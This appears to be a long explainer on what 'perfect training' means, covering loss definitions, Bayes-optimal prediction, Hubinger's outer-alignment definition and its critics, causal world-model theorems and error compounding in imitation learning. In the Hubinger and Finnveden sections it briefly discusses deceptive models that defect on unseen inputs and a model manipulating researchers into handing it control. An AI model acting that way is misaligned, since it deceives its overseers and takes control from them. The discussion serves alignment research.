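# What "perfect training" means: optimal loss on the inputs a model has seen, will see, or could see

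## Training loss, population loss and the ambiguity of "perfect training"

In machine learning, perfect training is an idealised learning process that goes as well as it possibly could, usually with unlimited data. People use the idea to reason about what a training method would produce if nothing went wrong. The phrase has no single technical meaning. A perfectly trained model might be one that gives the right answer on every example in its training data, on every input anyone ever gives it, or on every input anyone could give it. It might also be the model with the lowest average error. The ambiguity became apparent when *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defined a term in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want) using "the limit of perfect training and infinite data", and readers asked which data that meant.

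To tell the readings apart, we need a few definitions from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule inferred from examples will hold for new cases.

### Models, losses and samples

A model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. In a neural network, the function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and training sets their values. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the example of a conservation project to count the sea bass passing through a river. An underwater camera photographs whatever moves. Someone labels several days of pictures as "sea bass" or "not", and a learning algorithm uses the labelled pictures to produce a classifier, a model that sorts new pictures into the two groups. The labelled pictures are the training sample, and each example in it pairs an input *x* with its correct output *y*.

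A loss is a number that measures how bad the model's output is on one example; lower is better. Three losses matter here. The 0-1 loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The squared loss, used for numerical outputs, is the square of the difference between the output and the true value. The log loss, used for models that output probabilities, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Language models train on log loss, with the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the correct answer.

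The training loss of a model *f* is its average loss over the *n* examples in the training sample:

$$\text{training loss}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Textbooks call this average the empirical risk. Under 0-1 loss, it is the training error, the fraction of training examples the model gets wrong.

The river project cares about next month's pictures, though, and for those the theory needs an assumption. It supposes that there is an input distribution, a fixed set of probabilities with which different inputs and their correct outputs turn up, and that the training examples and all later ones are independent draws from it. The population loss is the expected loss on a fresh draw:

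$$\text{population loss}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

Nobody can compute the population loss exactly, because nobody knows the distribution. Experimenters estimate the loss on a test set, a separate batch of examples not used in training, as Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) do in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the distribution a mathematical idealisation, and it fits some fields badly. von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give the example of drug discovery, where chemists choose which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds are not a random sample of the compounds anyone might ask about.

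Even where the assumption holds, the two losses can differ widely. In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, the inputs are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below one half and +1 from there up. Their classifier stores the label of every training point and outputs +1 everywhere else. Its training error is zero, but its population error is one half, because a new number almost never matches a stored one and +1 is the correct label for only half of new numbers.

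### The best possible predictor and the loss it leaves

The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest possible population loss for a given distribution. For each input *x*, it gives the answer with the smallest expected loss, given how the correct outputs for that *x* vary. That answer depends on the loss as well as the distribution. In the table below, the middle column follows *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026), and the right-hand column follows *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (2016).

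| Loss | Bayes-optimal answer at input *x* | Population loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss | the most probable output | the average probability that some other output is correct |
| Squared loss | the mean of *y* given *x* | the average variance of *y* given *x* |
| Log loss | the full set of probabilities of *y* given *x* | the conditional entropy H(Y\|X), the average uncertainty about *y* once *x* is known |

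Sevetlidis compares two inputs for which the probability of the label "yes" is 0.55 and 0.95. Under 0-1 loss, the best answer to both is "yes", with unavoidable error rates of 0.45 and 0.05. Under log loss, the best model assigns "yes" its true probability for each input, but still loses about 0.69 nats on average on the first and 0.20 on the second.

The remaining part is the irreducible loss, which is the population loss of the Bayes-optimal predictor. It persists because inputs do not fully determine outputs. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give two causes, labelling mistakes and overlapping classes. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any rule that guesses sex from height will be wrong at least 40% of the time at that height. Even the best possible model can therefore have a population loss well above zero, so a training loss of zero is sometimes a bad sign. If a few of the river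 pictures are mislabelled, a classifier with zero training error has reproduced those mistakes, whereas the Bayes-optimal predictor would have given those pictures different labels.

For log loss the split is exact. Writing *p* for the true probabilities and *q* for the model's, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, set it out as

$$\text{population loss}(q) = H(Y|X) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q_x)\big]$$

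The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. Training can reduce this term but not the first. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted curves to the losses of language models of many sizes on web text from August 2026 and estimated the lowest possible loss at about 0.32 nats per byte, with a range of 0.26 to 0.33. This is an extrapolation, since no model has reached that loss.

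The floor also varies with the task. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts it at zero for arithmetic and other problems whose statement determines the answer, and says it is large for creative writing, where the prompt leaves out much of what determines the output, such as the reader's taste. Programming falls in between because many programs meet the same specification. The exact text is therefore uncertain, and the log loss on it stays positive even for a model whose programs always work.

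The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce, and the Bayes-optimal predictor has a definite answer only there. Younes's textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) defines this predictor up to a set of inputs of probability zero, because changing its answers on such a set does not change the population loss. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) therefore warns that the guarantee of optimality does not hold for inputs outside the support, unless one adds an assumption about how the pattern continues there. Zhao makes the related point that a model can behave badly on inputs that are possible but very rare and still perform extremely well on average.

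### What infinite data does

In a textbook, "infinite data" is shorthand for a limit. Fix one model and let the training sample grow. By the law of large numbers, the model's training loss converges to its population loss. For losses between 0 and 1 there is a bound on how fast this happens, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf credit to Chernoff and Hoeffding:

$$P\big(|\text{training loss} - \text{population loss}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

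With 10,000 examples, the chance that the two differ by 0.02 or more is below one in a thousand.

The bound covers a model chosen before the sample is drawn, but a learning algorithm chooses its model by how well it fits the sample. To guarantee that the best-fitting model has close to the lowest population loss in the class (the set of functions the algorithm can choose from), the gap between training loss and population loss must shrink for every model in the class at once as the sample grows. This condition is called uniform convergence.

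A classifier can fit an infinite sample perfectly and still not be the best predictor. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. In their example, the correct label is +1 with probability 0.9 at every input, so the Bayes-optimal predictor always answers +1 and errs 10% of the time. The nearest-neighbour classifier has zero training error, but it copies a −1 label about one time in ten, so it errs on about 18% of new inputs (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). More data does not help, because the share of −1 labels stays the same.

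Even an infinite sample, drawn at random and with repetitions from the support, provides no labels for inputs outside it. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that a learner can fail for this reason even when the support is infinite, because there may be infinitely many possible training points but none in the region where two candidate rules disagree.

"Infinite data" can also refer to a way of training. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) contrasts ordinary training, which goes over a fixed sample many times, with an ideal version that draws fresh examples at every step. The ideal version optimizes population loss directly, whereas ordinary training optimizes training loss.

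### Five inputs

A toy case with five possible inputs, A to E, shows how the readings of "perfect" differ. Each input has exactly one correct output, and errors are measured by 0-1 loss, so the irreducible loss is zero. The training sample happens to contain only A and B. In use, the model also receives C. D could appear but never does; at a frequency of 0.01, the chance of not seeing it in 100 draws is 37%. E lies outside the support for as long as the model is in service. Later, the world changes and E makes up a fifth of all inputs, while the other four keep their relative proportions. Such a difference between the training distribution and a later one is called a distribution shift.

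| Input | Frequency now | Frequency after the shift | In the training sample | Received in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.48 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.09 | 0.072 | no | yes |
| D | 0.01 | 0.008 | no | no |
| E | 0 | 0.20 | no | no |

Now take three models, each of them wrong on every input not listed beside it.

| Model is right on | Training error | Errors on inputs received in use | Population error now | Population error after the shift |
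|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | every C | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| A, B, C | 0 | none | 0.01 | 0.208 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | none | 0 | 0.20 |

All three models have the same training error. The first has a population error of 0.1, the combined frequency of the inputs absent from the training sample (statisticians call this the missing mass). The second makes no mistakes on the inputs it receives, but its population error is 0.01 because it is wrong on D, which could have occurred. The third has a population error of zero, so it is Bayes-optimal, but it would fail on E if its owners kept using it after the shift. A fourth model, right on all five inputs, would have the same population error today as the third. A larger training sample would add C and then D, but no sample from the present distribution would include E.

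"Perfectly trained" can mean four things. A model may be optimal on the training sample, which requires right answers only on A and B. It may be optimal on every input it is actually given, which adds C. It may be optimal on every input it could be given, which adds D, and also E if "could" extends to a changed world. Or it may be optimal on average over a distribution. Under the present frequencies, this also requires right answers on A, B, C and D, but only because some model can get all four right. If the available models could get at most three right, the one with the lowest average error would get D wrong, for an average error of 0.01, and no model would be right on every possible input. After the shift, the best model would get A, B and E right and C and D wrong.

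A fifth view is that one should not reason from the optimum. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected to the familiar plan of capturing what people want in a loss function, training an AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. According to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), Turner finds that each step either adds a serious and unnecessary difficulty or makes an unnecessary assumption. Someone who takes this view asks which of the three models training would actually produce, rather than which deserves to be called perfect.

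## Optimal on every input the model is actually given

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, considers a model perfectly trained if it gives the best possible answer to every input it receives, in training and in use. In the five-input example, such a model must be right on A, B and C. Hubinger proposed this reading in November 2020 in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* to explain a phrase in one of the post's definitions.

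### The definition and its footnote

The post divides the problem of making a safe AI into parts, one of which concerns the objective, the loss or reward that training optimises. Hubinger calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" is intent aligned. Loosely, an intent-aligned model is trying to do what people want. The exact definition uses the model's behavioural objective, which is the goal it appears to be pursuing, judging by its behaviour. The model is intent aligned if an agent that pursued that goal without ever making a mistake would do nothing that people would judge bad or dangerous. An objective of making as many paperclips as possible is not outer aligned, because more data would only produce a better paperclip maker.

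The other parts concern the trained model. It may have learned a goal that differs from the training objective, or it may pursue its goal badly in unfamiliar conditions. Hubinger counts both as failures of robustness. If the objective is outer aligned and neither failure occurs, the model behaves safely.

After a reader asked which distribution the infinite data came from, Hubinger added a footnote explaining that "perfect training" and "infinite data" in the post mean that the model's loss is optimal on every data point it ever encounters, including those it encounters in use. In a discussion under a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), Hubinger said that "infinite data" covered all the training data and all the deployment data. A model that fits a training sample of A and B but is wrong on C therefore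 fails Hubinger's standard the first time it is given C.

Write *G* for the set of inputs the model receives over its whole life. An objective is then outer aligned if

$$\text{for every function } f:\quad f \text{ has optimal loss on every } x \in G \;\Rightarrow\; f \text{ is intent aligned}$$

Hubinger meant "every function" literally. When a reader of an earlier version pointed out that the definition must refer to some class of models, Hubinger replied that the class was all functions, which was obviously too large but kept the definition fully general. One dangerous function with optimal loss is therefore enough to disqualify an objective.

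Another reader thought that this would disqualify every objective, because for any model with optimal loss, there is a second one that returns the same outputs and also hacks the computer it runs on. Hubinger answered by counting such side effects as part of the model's output, which helps only if the loss penalises them.

### Why count only actual inputs

No real model has optimal loss on every input it is given, but Hubinger had given a reason earlier in 2020 to consider models that do. A loss is a proxy for what people want, and a proxy that works with weak models can fail when stronger models optimize it further, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If even the models that minimize the loss are aligned, the proxy does not fail at the optimum, though it can still mislead before models reach it.

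The footnote's main purpose was to separate the question of what an objective rewards from the question of whether a model generalises. A commenter in the Wentworth thread gave the example of a model that must learn to leave mazes. The exit door is red in every training maze, but in other mazes it can be another colour. A reward for reaching red things is the wrong objective, because it would not teach the right behaviour in a maze with a blue door. The right objective is a reward for reaching the exit, though training on it could still produce a model that heads for red things.

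Suppose this model later meets a blue door and goes the wrong way. It has then done worse than it could have on an input it received, so Hubinger's definition excludes it from the models used to judge the objective. Its mistake counts as a robustness failure. If only the training mazes mattered, the red-seeking model would be optimal, and a sensible reward would not meet the definition because of it.

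Counting only actual inputs also avoids the counterfactual question of which inputs the model could have received. The answer to that question depends on how far one lets the imagined world differ from the real one, as with E in the five-input example. The actual inputs are all a matter of record once the model is no longer used.

In supervised learning, where each input comes with a correct output, Hubinger saw no need to choose a distribution either. A model with perfect loss is right on each data point, however often that point appears. The shift in the five-input example changes how often A, B and C appear, but a model that is right on all three stays right. The argument assumes that an input always has the same correct output, which Wentworth denied. It also assumes that some available model can get every input right. Hubinger conceded that the definition is harder to state for reinforcement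 learning, where a model's actions affect which inputs it receives next.

### The objection from memorisation

Richard Ngo, who also works on alignment, replied to the footnote that Hubinger must have meant all the data points the model *could* encounter, because a model encounters only finitely many and could otherwise meet the standard by memorising the answers. Hubinger rejected this change as "stronger than I need and harder to define". The definition required only the optimal answer to each input that the model actually received at some point.

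Another reader thought that this left Ngo's point standing, and turned it into a dilemma for the definition. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Whatever the objective, some lookup table has optimal loss on every input in the model's life, because there are finitely many of them.
2. An objective is outer aligned only if all models with optimal loss are intent aligned.
3. A lookup table is not intent aligned.
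4. Therefore no objective is outer aligned.

There are only two ways to keep the definition. One is to reject step 3 and accept that a table of stored answers can count as trying to do what people want. The other is to change what "optimal" covers so that step 1 fails.

Step 1 is true, but the table in Ngo's objection already contains the correct answer to C. A learner that memorises its training sample stores only the answers to A and B, and guesses on C. With ten possible outputs, it has a one in ten chance of being right on C, and a one in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of being right on all of 20 different new inputs. Copying answers from the training sample will therefore almost never produce a table like Ngo's, so the objection is weak as a prediction about training. The dilemma remains, because the definition covers every function, including those that no training procedure would find.

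Step 3 is more open to doubt. Under Hubinger's exact definition, whether the table is intent aligned depends on what goal it appears to pursue. Its answers to A, B and C match those of a model that pursues the training objective without error. If that objective is a good one, an observer who sees only these answers has every reason to call the table intent aligned, which would make step 3 false. An observer who also tries D and E will find arbitrary answers and may conclude something else. Hubinger's account of the behavioural objective imagines recovering it from infinite data, which suggests the second observer. In that case, whether a model is intent aligned depends partly on inputs it could have received, which Hubinger had excluded from the meaning of "optimal".

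Another reader of the post noticed the same ambiguity. Suppose a robot's only goal is to beat someone at chess. A weak robot looks for good moves, but a stronger one might work out how to drug its opponent's tea. Is the goal aligned if it does no harm given the abilities and opportunities the robot will actually have, or only if it would do no harm given any abilities and opportunities? Hubinger eventually defined intent alignment by the optimal policy for the goal, which leans towards the second, more demanding answer.

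### A spotless record on the five inputs

To see how much the definition leaves open, suppose each of the five inputs has ten possible outputs, one of them correct. The number of functions with optimal loss then depends on how many of the five inputs the model receives before its owners retire it.

| Inputs received over the model's life | Functions with optimal loss on all of them |
|---|---|
| A | 10,000 |
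| A and B | 1,000 |
| A, B and C | 100 |
| A, B, C and D | 10 |
| all five | 1 |

An objective is outer aligned only if every function counted in the right-hand column is intent aligned. A shorter model life means more such functions, which makes it harder for the objective to be outer aligned. This is odd, because the definition was supposed to depend only on the objective, not on how long the model is used.

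Suppose one of the wrong outputs for D would do serious harm. Of the 100 functions that are right on A, B and C, ten give that output for D. The model is never given D, so none of the ten ever causes that harm.

There is a good case for calling them harmless, since every answer they ever gave was correct and Hubinger's broadest notion of alignment concerns the actions an agent takes. A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, applies a similar test to the motives of AI systems. It requires the motives to add up to safe behaviour on any dangerous inputs "that the AI is in fact exposed to", where a dangerous input is one that gives the AI an opportunity to go rogue. Calling them harmless seems right once they will receive no more inputs.

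The definition is much less satisfactory before deployment begins. Suppose one of these ten functions is deployed many times, for 100 inputs each time. D never appears in only about 37% of the deployments, and in the other 63% the function gives the harmful output. The function and the objective are the same in every deployment. "Optimal" therefore describes a model together with the inputs it received, but someone deciding whether to release a model has only the model. To apply Hubinger's standard at that point, they would have to forecast which inputs will arrive, and the definition places no condition on the answers to any others.

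The same gap affects what Hubinger says about deception. A deceptive model behaves well until it sees a chance to do otherwise. In the Wentworth thread, Hubinger argued that such a model cannot be optimal in the limit of infinite data, because it must defect on some data point, and that deception is therefore never the fault of the objective. But if the model would defect only on D, and D never arrives, its loss is optimal on every input it gets. Few people would call it intent aligned. It therefore disqualifies the objective, as the lookup table might have, and it can't be dismissed, as the lookup table could, on the grounds that it wasn't really trying to do anything.

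If this model received infinitely many independent draws, D would eventually appear with probability one and expose it, though E still would not appear. The footnote loses this guarantee because it replaces the infinite data with the inputs the model actually receives during its life. Another participant in the thread, who had discussed the matter with Hubinger, took "infinite data" to mean that every possible input appears in training. That reading would make the argument about deception work, but it amounts to the amendment Hubinger refused when Ngo suggested it.

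### Finnveden on optimal prediction

The footnote works better when a model's only job is to answer people's questions. Lukas Finnveden used it in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* (2021) to dispute Hubinger's judgement of several proposals for building safe AI. One proposal was to train a system only on science and engineering questions. Hubinger had called it probably outer misaligned because it depended on prediction, and an ideal predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis might be dangerous.

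Finnveden first pointed out that imitating a person means predicting what they will do and then doing it, so if prediction were misaligned, imitation, which Hubinger favoured, would be too. Finnveden then argued from the footnote that if an optimal model has the best loss on every data point it encounters, a model that answers every science question correctly cannot work against people, because changing any answer would make it wrong. All 100 functions that are right on A, B and C give the same answers to those inputs. They differ on D and E, but a system that acts only by answering cannot do harm with an answer nobody asks for.

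The argument cannot be used to tell whether a model is optimal. Finnveden warned that a dangerous model could predict well in training and validation and sacrifice accuracy only once deployed.

In the comments, Finnveden put the standard for a language model more simply, saying that it "correctly predicts every word it's asked to predict". The alternative standard, the lowest total loss over the whole history of the world, could reward very different behavior. For example, some string of text might drive the researchers reading it mad and make them hand control to the model. Printing it would require a few wrong predictions, but the model could then give itself easy text to predict indefinitely. That might well give the lowest total loss, but the model would fail the word-by-word standard at its first wrong prediction.

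Finnveden thought the word-by-word standard was closer to what training selects for. Even if predicting some word always brings a small penalty and then ten easy questions, each update still pushes the model away from that word. A critic tentatively agreed for plain gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce the loss, but expected that the opposite could happen if an outer loop also tuned the settings of the training process.

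Even the word-by-word standard does not always determine what the model will do. When a prediction can influence the event it is about, several predictions might each come true if the model made them. Finnveden's solution, which follows from the word "every" in Hubinger's definition, is to call the loss outer aligned only if every combination of optimal predictions is safe.

Calling a model optimal on C also requires knowing the right output for C. In chess, a program can check who won, and a prediction of what a camera will record can be checked against the recording. But where people label the training examples, they normally stop when training ends. Finnveden proposes that the right answer to a later input is whatever the labeller would have said about it. Hubinger's reading therefore still needs a counterfactual about labels, although it avoids one about which inputs arrive.

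*Pop quiz* (2023) finds a similar problem in sorting failures into outer misalignment (roughly, a bad objective) and inner misalignment (roughly, a model that has learned the wrong goal). Its author put two scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. Most called the first an outer failure and almost all called the second an inner one, although the second was the same scenario with more information. The post argues that sorting failures by their objective requires choosing a counterfactual.

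The choice is especially hard for text from the web. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned by predicting such text, and people then gave it prompts that nobody had written before. For a prompt like "Hi I'm Lukas and…" there may be no real continuation to compare with the model's. There is also no particular labeller whose answer we could imagine while keeping the rest of the world fixed, because the prompt is itself evidence about who is writing.

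One of Finnveden's suggestions was to consider every history that quantum randomness could have produced since some past date, and keep only those in which someone had trained a model of the same design on exactly the same text by 2020. Most of these histories would also contain text that the researchers had not used. The optimal model is the one that best predicts this unused text on average, with each history weighted by its quantum probability. Finnveden considered the definition mostly sound but was wary of how contrived it was, and thought there ought to be a simpler way to say what the right answer would have been.

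## Optimal on every input the model could be given

Ngo wanted "perfect" to cover every input a model could receive. One argument for this is that training produces a function with an answer for every input, tried or untried. In the five-input example, a model that is right on A, B and C already has some answer to D and to E when its owners release it. People who ask what a perfectly trained model would do usually want to know about such untried inputs, since they can look up the model's answers to the others.

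Programmers hold their own work to this standard. A sorting routine that has sorted every list it ever received still has a bug if it would fail on some other list. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) argues that because people design algorithms for general use, there may be no known distribution of inputs to average over, so it is natural to require the right answer every time. This standard depends only on the model and the task, whereas Hubinger's also depends on which inputs the model happens to receive.

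The word "could" still needs a definition, and there are at least three to choose from.

### Every input in the support

On the narrowest definition, the inputs a model could be given are those with a probability above zero, however small, under the training distribution. A perfectly trained model must give the best possible answer to each of them. In the example, these inputs are A, B, C and D but not E.

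If the inputs can be listed and some available model is right on all of them, the models that meet the support standard are the same ones that have the lowest population loss, because a mistake on any input with positive probability raises the average loss. But a model that is wrong only on a very rare input can still do extremely well on average, as Zhao noted, even though it fails the support standard.

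### Every input in the domain

A wider definition takes in the whole domain, meaning everything the function accepts as an input, whether or not the distribution ever produces it. The maximum then replaces the average:

$$\text{worst-case loss}(f) = \max_x \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y) \mid x\big]$$

*Beyond Statistical Learning* calls learning to this standard "exact learning" and notes that the worst-case loss equals the highest population loss the model could have under any distribution of inputs. Population loss is an average, so it can't exceed the loss on the worst input, and it equals that loss when the distribution produces only that input. A model with a low worst-case loss therefore does well however the input frequencies change, provided the correct outputs for each input stay the same. In the example, the model that is right on A to D has a population error of zero but a worst-case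 error of one, because it is wrong on E.

The model with the best average loss may not have the best worst-case loss. For example, a heater might have one fixed setting between 0 and 10. The right setting is 0 on mild days, which make up 90% of the year, and 10 on cold days. The loss is the squared difference between the fixed setting and the right one.

| Fixed setting | Loss on mild days | Loss on cold days | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
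|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81 | 9 | 81 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

No setting has an average loss below 1 or a worst-case loss below 5. The conflict arises only because the setting is fixed. A heater that responded to the weather could use 0 on mild days and 10 on cold ones, and would be best by both measures. In general, if every function is available, picking the best answer to each input separately is optimal both on average and in the worst case.

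A model can have the lowest possible worst-case loss without giving the best answer to every input. In the earlier example, the label "yes" has probability 0.55 for the first input and 0.95 for the second. No model can get its worst-case error below 0.45, because of the first input. A model that always answers "yes" to the first input but answers "yes" to the second only 60% of the time still has a worst-case error of 0.45, although it errs on the second input 41% of the time when it could err only 5% of the time. Regret accounts for this by subtracting the loss of the best possible answer to each input from the model's loss on that input. A model is optimal on every input exactly when its largest regret is zero.

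### Every shift in a stated family

A change in the world can also alter the right answer to a familiar input. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have a disease, and 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy show a certain sign. The best rule is to call a patient ill if the sign is present, which is wrong 10% of the time. Then the hospital starts using a drug that gives every patient the sign.

If the disease causes the sign, the sign now carries no information. The best guess is that each patient is healthy, which is wrong 20% of the time, while the old rule classifies everyone as ill and is wrong 80% of the time. If instead the sign causes the disease, about 69% of patients will now be ill and the old rule is still the best one. Even though patients with the sign were already in the support, we couldn't tell the two cases apart with infinite data from the original hospital, because both imply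 the same frequencies there.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, worked out how much an agent must know to cope with all such changes. They describe the environment with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and the probabilities of each variable given its causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and a utility function scores the result. A shift is an intervention on the network. Their family of shifts contains every "local" intervention, which changes the value of a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables. The rule might set the variable to a constant, add a fixed amount to it, or swap yes and no. The family also contains mixtures, which apply one of several interventions with given probabilities.

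The theorem needs a few assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that the utility depends on. The best policy (the agent's rule for choosing a decision) must differ between at least some environments. The agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no chance to retrain. Now suppose that, for every shift σ in the family, its policy π comes within δ of the best achievable expected utility:

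$$\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_\sigma^{\pi'}[U] - \mathbb{E}_\sigma^{\pi}[U] \le \delta$$

If δ is zero, then for almost all such tasks the agent's policies fully determine the arrows and probabilities of everything upstream of the utility. If δ is small but positive, the policies determine an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that anyone with an approximate causal model can work out low-regret policies for these shifts.

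The proof recovers the network by finding where the agent changes its decision. Suppose option 1 beats option 0 by an unknown amount *g* under one intervention. A second intervention forces the relevant variables to chosen values, so the utility function is enough to calculate that option 1 is worse there by, say, one unit. If the two interventions are mixed and an optimal agent switches to option 1 when the share of the first rises to 25%, then 0.25*g* = 0.75, so *g* is 3. Enough measurements of this kind fix every probability in the network. The words "almost all" exclude finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its expected value. The agent's choices cannot reveal such a variable because no optimal decision depends on it.

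This is much stronger than anything that follows from optimality on one distribution. To be optimal in the original hospital, a model needs only the right guess for patients with and without the sign. To have low regret under every shift, it also needs information about what causes what, which data from one distribution generally does not contain. However, the theorem concerns what someone could compute from the agent's policies, and does not establish whether the agent uses anything like a causal diagram when it decides. It also assumes robustness to interventions on every variable in the environment, and an agent that copes with fewer shifts may have learned only part of the network.

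Later work relaxes these conditions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a factory robot that moves and alters products. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals and keep the environment fixed. Their agent can pursue any sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability *P* of each transition between states, with an error of at most

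$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability one half, a failure rate of 10% and sequences of up to 101 sub-goals, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.075. An agent that optimizes only for the next step can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

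The agent need not do well on every goal. In a simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate transition probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved a version of the theorem for low average regret, and covered agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. These agents must track the distinctions that their tasks test, but need not track others. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that the agent knows which task or environment it is in. Whatever the agent has learned about the world must then be stored in its memory of its own experience.

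### Inputs that depend on the model

In many tasks a model's outputs affect what it sees next, so the set of inputs it could receive depends on the model. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer a car in a video game by copying a person. Its error on frames outside the training data was close to its error on the training frames, but it still drove off the road. One small mistake moved the car away from the centre of the lane, and the unfamiliar frames it then saw led to more mistakes.

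Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose the task has *T* steps, and on the inputs that the demonstrator encounters, the model's average error rate per step is ε. The upper limit takes four steps to derive:

1. Until its first mistake, the model's inputs are the ones the demonstrator would have met.
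2. The chance that it has made a mistake by any given step is at most the sum of the error rates up to that step, which is at most *T*ε.
3. In the worst case, it never recovers from a mistake and errs at every step afterwards.
4. The chance of an error at any one step is then at most *T*ε, so the expected number of errors over *T* steps is at most *T* × *T*ε = *T*²ε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the simple case in which the error rate ε is the same at every step. The first mistake comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)<sup>*t*−1</sup>, and all *T* − *t* + 1 steps from that one to the end count as errors. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of errors over 100 steps is about 4.9, compared with 0.1 if a mistake did not affect later steps. Over 200 steps it is about 18.8, nearly four times as many as over 100.

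If ε is exactly zero, the model never makes a first mistake, so a model that is perfect on the demonstrator's inputs is also perfect on its own inputs. But a model that is almost perfect on the demonstrator's inputs may do badly on its own inputs. Someone who reasons only about the perfect model can miss this.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed training the model on the inputs its own actions lead to. In the paper's method, DAgger, the current model drives while the demonstrator records what they would have done at each moment. The method adds these corrections to the earlier data, trains a new model on all of it, and repeats. The training data comes to include examples of the car at the edge of the road and of how to steer back.

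The guarantee depends on *u*, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. A model with error rate ε on its own inputs has a total cost at most *uT*ε higher than the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and this limit grows only in proportion to *T*. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the limit is quadratic again. Bagnell reports that in the racing game, ordinary imitation failed three or four times a lap and more data did not fix this, while DAgger soon brought the failures close to zero.

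*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) accepts the *T*²ε limit for a given error rate, but shows that plain imitation makes better use of the demonstrations when trained with log loss. The number of demonstrations needed grows with *T* rather than *T*² if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, some available model can match the demonstrator exactly, and the model uses the same parameters at every step. Without further assumptions, correcting the model as it acts cannot improve on this.

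Whether errors compound depends on the conditions. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), which treats next-token prediction as a kind of imitation, finds that errors can compound when no available model matches the source of the text. For continuous actions such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look benign.

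Language models face the same mismatch, since they learn to continue text from a fixed collection but in use continue text they have written themselves. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) describes a remedy called on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the text and a stronger teacher model supplies its probabilities for each next token. According to *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the training of Qwen3.5, MiMo-V2 and DeepSeek-V4 includes this method. Errors can still build up, because once the student drifts into text the teacher would rarely write, later rounds of training can reinforce the drift.

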